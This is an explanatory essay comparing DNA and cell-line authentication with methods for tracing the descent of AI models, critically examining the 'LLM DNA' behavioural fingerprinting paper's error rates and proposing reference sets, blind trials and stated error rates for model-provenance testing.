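Cultured cells violate several of these assumptions, which makes them a better comparison for models than people are. Cancer cells gain and lose whole chromosomes. A culture that starts with two alleles at a locus may slowly lose one of them as cells without it take over. In some lines the machinery that repairs copying errors is defective, so the repeats keep growing and shrinking. This is called microsatellite instability, and the extra alleles it produces can look like contamination.

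A lost marker can lead laboratories to misidentify a cell line. MDA-MB-435 came from a man's melanoma, but laboratories used it for years as a model of breast cancer in women. It has two X chromosomes and has lost a large part of the Y chromosome, including the Y form of amelogenin, so it looked female. Researchers established its origin in 2014 by comparing the melanoma line with the patient's serum, kept since 1975. This marker is often lost. In one large collection, about 45% of the lines reportedly derived from men had no Y form of amelogenin.

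Contamination has caused even more damage. In the late 1960s, Stanley Gartler showed that 18 widely used cell lines were actually HeLa, a fast-growing cervical cancer line. The Assay Guidance Manual reports that at least 209 misidentified lines are known to be HeLa. It also cites a review of reports on 3,630 human cell lines, in which an average of 22.5% were misidentified. These errors are mainly due to a lack of testing rather than flaws in the test. Most lines established before 2000 can't be checked against their donors because nobody kept the original tissue.

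STR profiles also distinguish poorly between nearly identical individuals. Breeders make laboratory mice of one strain as alike as possible, so it is very difficult to tell which animal a cell line came from. Light fine-tunes of one base model present a similar problem.

The sources of a mixed cell culture are easier to tell apart than those of a merged model, because each kind of cell keeps its own alleles. The supposed thyroid line BHP18-21 has three or more alleles at seven of nine loci, and a database search found alleles of both a thyroid line and a melanoma line among them. Merging models averages the parents' weights, so the original values no longer appear in the file.

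### What is easier with models

Models are also easier to preserve unchanged than cells. Copying a checkpoint adds no mutations, so the millionth download can be identical to the first. A developer can keep the original for decades at little cost, whereas a frozen cell sample is finite and the cells grown from it start to change.

A tester with two files can also compare far more than a biologist normally does, because a digest covers every bit of a file. The 13 STR loci cover less than 0.0004% of the human genome, so two samples that match perfectly at those loci may differ almost anywhere else.

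If the files differ, the tester can still look for traces of training that survive fine-tuning, such as Thakur and Khoury's residual signatures. These comparisons use millions of numbers rather than the 26 in an STR profile, so they may provide stronger evidence of descent. However, nobody can calculate a random match probability for them as forensic scientists do for STR profiles.

All these advantages require the weights. An auditor who can only send questions to a service has to rely on behaviour.

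### "LLM DNA"

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, propose a behavioural equivalent of a genome. They treat a model as a function from texts to scores for every possible reply. A model's "DNA" is a short list of numbers τ, and for any two models f and g it has to satisfy

c₁ × d(f, g) ≤ ‖τ_f − τ_g‖ ≤ c₂ × d(f, g),

where d is the difference in behaviour, ‖τ_f − τ_g‖ is the distance between the two lists, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. With c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 1.1, two models whose behaviour differs by 10 units must have DNA between 9 and 11 units apart.

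Wu and colleagues derive two properties from this definition. *Inheritance*, which follows from the right-hand inequality, means that a small change to a model, such as fine-tuning, produces a descendant with similar DNA. *Genetic determinism*, which follows from the left-hand inequality, means that models with similar DNA behave alike. But the derivation of inheritance assumes, without proving it, that fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour only a little.

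The paper also proves that such lists exist for any finite set of models. The proof uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that a random projection can shorten long lists of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between the lists. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Because the lemma applies to lists of numbers of any kind, the existence of LLM DNA gives no specific information about how models descend from one another.

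In practice, Wu and colleagues extract the DNA as follows:

1. They give a model 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public benchmarks.
2. A separate language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. They join the 600 lists end to end.
4. They multiply the result by a fixed random matrix to make it shorter.

The method needs no weights or training, and adding a new model doesn't change the DNA of the others. The team applied it to 305 models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters, from 153 organisations.

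The test of whether the DNA reveals relationships used 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs treated as independent. A classifier was trained on 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest, about 33 pairs, in five repetitions. The AUROC was 0.979 with the default model for representing answers and 0.992 with the best alternative. PhyloLM, an earlier method that borrows a measure of genetic distance, reached 0.788. Prompts made of 100 random words worked about as well as the benchmark questions, with an AUROC of 0.987.

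The classifier would still flag many unrelated pairs in a search. With the default settings, it found 95.7% of related pairs, and 89.8% of the pairs it flagged were listed as related. Since half of the pairs were unrelated, these figures imply that it flagged about 11% of unrelated pairs. The 305 models form 46,360 pairs. If only the 83 listed pairs were related, the classifier would find 79 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 others.

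This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic. Hugging Face's records are incomplete, so some of the 5,000 would be real relatives. Wu and colleagues suggest that undocumented relationships explain part of their error rate. A stricter threshold would also reduce false matches. But each test included only about 17 unrelated pairs, far too few to confirm the very low false match rate that a large search needs.

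The DNA also depends on the questions. When Wu and colleagues computed it from two separate sets of benchmarks, the two sets of distances between models had a correlation of 0.78, so one accounts for only about 61% of the variation in the other. They nonetheless conclude that the structure of the DNA doesn't depend on the sampled data. The prompt format matters too. Leaving out the chat template (the formatting a chat model normally expects) raised the classifier's accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points.

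### Descent or resemblance?

LLM DNA can't distinguish descent from resemblance, because it is defined only by behaviour. Two independently trained models that behaved identically would have identical DNA, while a descendant that no longer behaved like its parent would have very different DNA. Forensic scientists choose markers that reveal nothing about a person's traits, whereas LLM DNA summarises a model's traits. In biological terms, it describes the phenotype (observable characteristics) rather than the genome.

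The experiments don't remove this ambiguity. Random pairs of models usually differ in family and often in size and purpose, so they are easy to distinguish from a model and its fine-tune. A harder test would include models that different teams trained separately on similar text. Wu and colleagues did compare Llama 2 7B with four related and four independent models from an earlier study. They report a clear boundary between the two groups, but they drew it with a flexible classifier fitted to those same eight points, which could have separated almost any two groups of four.

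Wu and colleagues' interpretation of two other models has the same weakness. The model cards for vicuna-7b-v1.1 and orca-2-13b name Llama as the base but don't give the version. On a map of the 305 models, Vicuna lies among the base versions of Llama and Orca 2 among the chat versions, so they take these versions to be the likely parents. But Orca 2 could also lie near the chat versions because its own training taught it to answer like a chat model.

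The distance between a fine-tuned model's DNA and its parent's is a poor guide to how much training separates them. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on ten maths examples moved its DNA by 0.69. Instead using 10,000 examples, a thousand times as many, moved it by 0.80, which is only 16% further.

Wu and colleagues also built an evolutionary tree with neighbour-joining, a standard algorithm in biology. The tree's branches broadly follow the order in which model families appeared, and the researchers count the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as evolution within a lineage. But Meta trained Llama 3 from scratch, so this branch reflects a shared developer and similar methods rather than inherited weights. Neighbour-joining produces a tree from any table of distances, whether or not the items descend from one another. The researchers placed the root halfway along the longest path in the tree, which is reliable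 only if all branches evolve at about the same rate, but they report that Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than Llama.

Unrelated people can also look like relatives in a DNA test, but testing more markers is a good way to detect these false matches. *Evaluation of a Custom SNP Panel* describes a comparison of 7.8 million pairs of people not registered as relatives. In 33 pairs, the two people shared an allele at all 20 loci, as a parent and child would. When the researchers examined thousands of additional markers, all 33 pairs had as many mismatches as other unrelated pairs.

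Adding markers resolved these cases because each one gave largely independent evidence about descent. Adding prompts to LLM DNA doesn't have the same effect, because it only makes the measurement of behavioural distance more precise. In their conference slides, Wu and colleagues suggest using the method for licensing audits and for checking services. Like other black-box tests, it could help a licensor choose which models to investigate, but it can't prove copying.

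### What a model standard could borrow

Reference materials should transfer well from biological testing to model weights. A standards body could publish a set of checkpoints with digests and known histories, including a base model, its 8-bit and 4-bit versions, several fine-tunes, a merge, a distilled student and an independent model trained on the same text. Every tester could then run the same positive and negative controls, as DNA laboratories do with each batch. The set would be easier to maintain than a biological one because files can be copied exactly.

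**Blind trials** would also transfer to AI models. The organiser would give several laboratories models or endpoints without saying which were genuine, then compare their verdicts with the truth. The FBI and NIST ran a related exercise before the change to 20 loci, in which crime laboratories tried the new kits on DNA with known profiles. ISHI News' *Countdown to 2017* reports that 11 laboratories took part in the validation study. The exercise also checked whether kits from different manufacturers gave equivalent results. One kit can miss an allele that another detects, as Moretti and colleagues found in 12 cases. A trial for models should include honest services with unusual settings, since those cause many of the false accusations.

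**Stated error rates** are just as useful for models, provided that testers report them separately for each kind of comparison. Butler and colleagues give different rates for siblings and half-siblings, and a model tester could do the same for fine-tunes, merges and distilled students. The samples also need to be larger. *Match criteria for human cell line authentication* describes testing the 2011 edition's criteria on 2,279 profiles from four cell banks, and about half of those profiles belonged to sets of related lines. Error rates for models would also need a date, because next year's models may resemble one another more than this year's.

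The FBI's handling of errors in its allele frequency tables is also worth copying. When its laboratory retested the samples behind the tables, it found errors that affected 255 of 1,239 frequencies. The laboratory published corrected tables and measured the effect on past calculations, which was possible because it still had the samples. Moretti, Moreno and Onorato (2017), in *Genotyping Errors in the FBI STR Allele Frequency Database*, report that the corrections changed the probability of a profile by less than a factor of two.

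Tests of AI models can only partly adopt the fixed list of markers used in biological identity tests. A standard for comparing weights could specify which matrices to examine and keep that list for years, at least within one architecture. A standard for black-box tests has to keep replacing its questions, so it could fix only the method for choosing them and setting the threshold.

The numerical thresholds don't transfer to models. The 80% rule for cell lines depends on how many alleles human donors share and how much their cells drift in culture, and neither quantity has a counterpart that is stable across models. A significance level, such as the 5% that MPAI uses for one of its marks, is no substitute, because it is only as reliable as its assumptions about unrelated models.

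Random match probabilities transfer worst from biological tests to tests of AI models. An expert could multiply the probabilities of a model's answers, truthfully report one in a billion under the product rule, and still be badly wrong about the chance of a false match. It would be more honest to report how many independently trained models the expert compared, how similar their training was to the suspect model's, and how many of them matched.
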